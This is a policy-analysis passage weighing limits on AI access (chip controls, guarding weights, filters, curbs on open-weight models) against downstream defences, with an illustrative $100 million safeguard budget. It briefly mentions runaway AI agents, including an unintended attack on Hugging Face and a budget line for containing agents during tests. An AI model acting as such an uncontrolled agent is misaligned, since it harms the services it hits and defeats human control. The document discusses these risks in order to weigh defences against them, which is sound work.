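*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes limits on a much larger scale. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superpowers can restrain one another's intentions by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. Terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit their capabilities instead. In the formula, threats lower $r$ among states, and nonproliferation (preventing dangerous technology from spreading) lowers $N$ among everybody else.

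Hendrycks and colleagues propose three sets of safeguards. The first would control chips. Sellers of the most advanced ones would need licences that identify the recipient, and a chip could check its own location and shut down if moved to a forbidden country. The second would protect model weights from terrorists and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues think that keeping out the best foreign intelligence services is implausible and would drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. The third would prevent misuse of public systems. Developers would use filters and identity checks, and governments would test these safeguards. A developer would also be presumed partly liable if its AI helped cause a disaster.

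This approach relies on several layers of protection because each is expected to let some attackers through. The three layers are protection of model weights, safeguards on public systems, and control of chips. If each independently stopped nine attackers in ten, only one in 1,000 would get through all three. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, which defeats the first two layers together. Only the control of chips would be left, and one attacker in ten would get through.

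Hendrycks and colleagues present this as a temporary measure. They think it gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, which would lower $D$.

### The case for defending downstream

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues against relying on such limits. It first argues that a model usually lacks the context to determine whether a request is harmful. A phishing attack involves looking up an employee, writing a persuasive email and using the password that the employee gives away. The first two tasks are ordinary, and the model that writes the email has no information about what the attacker will do with it. Refusing such requests would also block honest marketers.

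Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences where attacks arrive. For phishing these are email filters, browser warnings and staff training, and for biological weapons they are controls on buying materials and on synthesis.

They also argue that limits on who has powerful AI would be hard to enforce and dangerous to depend on. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and as costs fall, governments would need ever harsher controls to enforce the limits. If a model leaked anyway, a society that had relied on secrecy would be unprepared. Concentrating AI in a few companies would create shared weaknesses like those that let computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. It would also give only those companies' researchers the access that safety research needs.

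On the enforcement problem, *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying that nobody can control a technology that becomes a hundred times cheaper in half a decade. At that rate, about 2.5 times cheaper each year, a model that costs $100 million to train now would cost about $1 million in five years. The paper nevertheless doubts that the spread of AI will produce a vulnerable world like Bostrom's, though it warns societies against rushing ahead without safeguards and resilience.

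The argument from context is strong against safeguards that depend on judging a user's intent. It is weaker against limits on $N$, because a company that withholds advanced virology from the public doesn't have to guess why anybody wants it. The argument from concentration is harder to answer. Having fewer owners reduces the danger from isolated extremists but increases the danger that one owner will seize power, so the same government policy could lower Type-1 risk and raise Type-2a risk.

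Narayanan and Kapoor say that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because the information is already online and the same defences work in both cases. This fits the modest results of Hong and colleagues' trial. Their argument would be much weaker if an AI system could direct an automated laboratory, though screening the laboratory's customers would still help.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, concedes that limits on access may help in the short run by giving defenders time. It points out that free programs have found software flaws faster than any human for years, and that defenders adopted them as standard tools. But schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that governments have been slow to build resilience,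 because that requires many agencies to work together, whereas one order can restrict a company.

Both sides therefore want time for defences. Open-weight models catch up in 4 to 7 months, which is long enough for software makers to distribute many patches. A delay of a few months would help much less against a pandemic, because a country can hardly vaccinate its population in advance against a pathogen nobody has identified. This makes the case for a lasting limit stronger in biology than in cybersecurity.

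### Whether to restrict open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run it without refusals, classifiers, identity checks or the risk of a ban, but prosecution, DNA screening, vaccines and patches still work. Hendrycks and colleagues think publishing the weights of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction could be far worse than a rival superpower stealing the weights, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to use such weapons. They propose an international agreement against publishing models as capable as expert virologists.

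Narayanan and Kapoor would rather encourage open models, which increase competition, give defenders tools and let outsiders study the risks. Hugging Face, for example, needed an open model to analyse the attack on it. Narayanan and Kapoor think enforcing a ban on open models would mean licensing developers and eventually restricting what researchers publish. They compare this with the American government's controls on encryption software, which courts and officials later reversed. They ask supporters of restrictions to say where those would end.

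The virology line is a fairly good answer to that challenge because it restricts only one ability. But that ability is hard to measure. In Hong and colleagues' trial, written biology tests were a poor guide to how much the models helped novices, so a line based on such tests might ban models that make little difference. Waiting for laboratory trials could allow a dangerous model to be released before the results are in. The agreement would also need China, whose companies publish some of the best open models. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that China would agree out of self-interest, since terrorists with a pathogen would threaten everyone.

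Developers can't recall published weights, which is a good reason to delay publication when a model might greatly help with biological weapons. It is a weaker reason in cybersecurity, where open models also help defenders and victims can repair most of the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this argument. They say closed models may be easier to monitor and open ones could make a future superintelligence harder to control, so policymakers should promote openness cautiously and be ready to change course.

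### One budget, allocated twice

Suppose a government has $100 million to spend on these safeguards. The first budget in the table follows the ranking by intent, which puts biological weapons, cyberattack and fraud joint first. This budget favours measures that stop or punish a culprit. The second follows the ranking by spread, which puts biological weapons first, cyberattack second and runaway agents third. The amounts are illustrative, and other people could turn the same rankings into different budgets.

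| Measure | By intent ($ million) | By spread ($ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating and prosecuting fraud, theft and image abuse | 30 | 5 | down |
| Monitoring and banning accounts | 15 | 5 | down |
| Oversight of state and corporate surveillance | 10 | 0 | down |
| Refusals and classifiers | 10 | 10 | none |
| Patches and backups for shared services | 15 | 15 | none |
| Screening DNA orders | 10 | 15 | up |
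| Identity checks, tiered access and guarding weights | 5 | 15 | up |
| Vaccines and outbreak detection | 5 | 20 | up |
| Containing AI agents during tests | 0 | 15 | up |

When harms are ranked by spread, prosecution falls furthest because it does little about people who can't be deterred and because fraud ranks low. Vaccines rise because they still work when so many people have the ability to cause harm that somebody will probably succeed. They would also help if a well-meaning laboratory had an accident.

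The two weakest choices are spending nothing on safeguards against runaway agents and spending nothing on safeguards against surveillance. The first means ignoring the attack on Hugging Face because nobody intended it. The second means ignoring what happened in Mali, and it would be especially unwise in a budget that also concentrates powerful AI in fewer hands.

Every other measure gets some money in both budgets. The budgets have $55 million in common, which is the sum of the smaller figures in each row, and the other $45 million depends on the ranking. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust decisions based on estimated probabilities of AI disaster, which vary by orders of magnitude between forecasters. They prefer "no regret" measures, which help whichever view of AI turns out to be right. Most of the $55 million goes to such measures, though they would probably move the $5 million for access controls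 to patches, backups and DNA screening.
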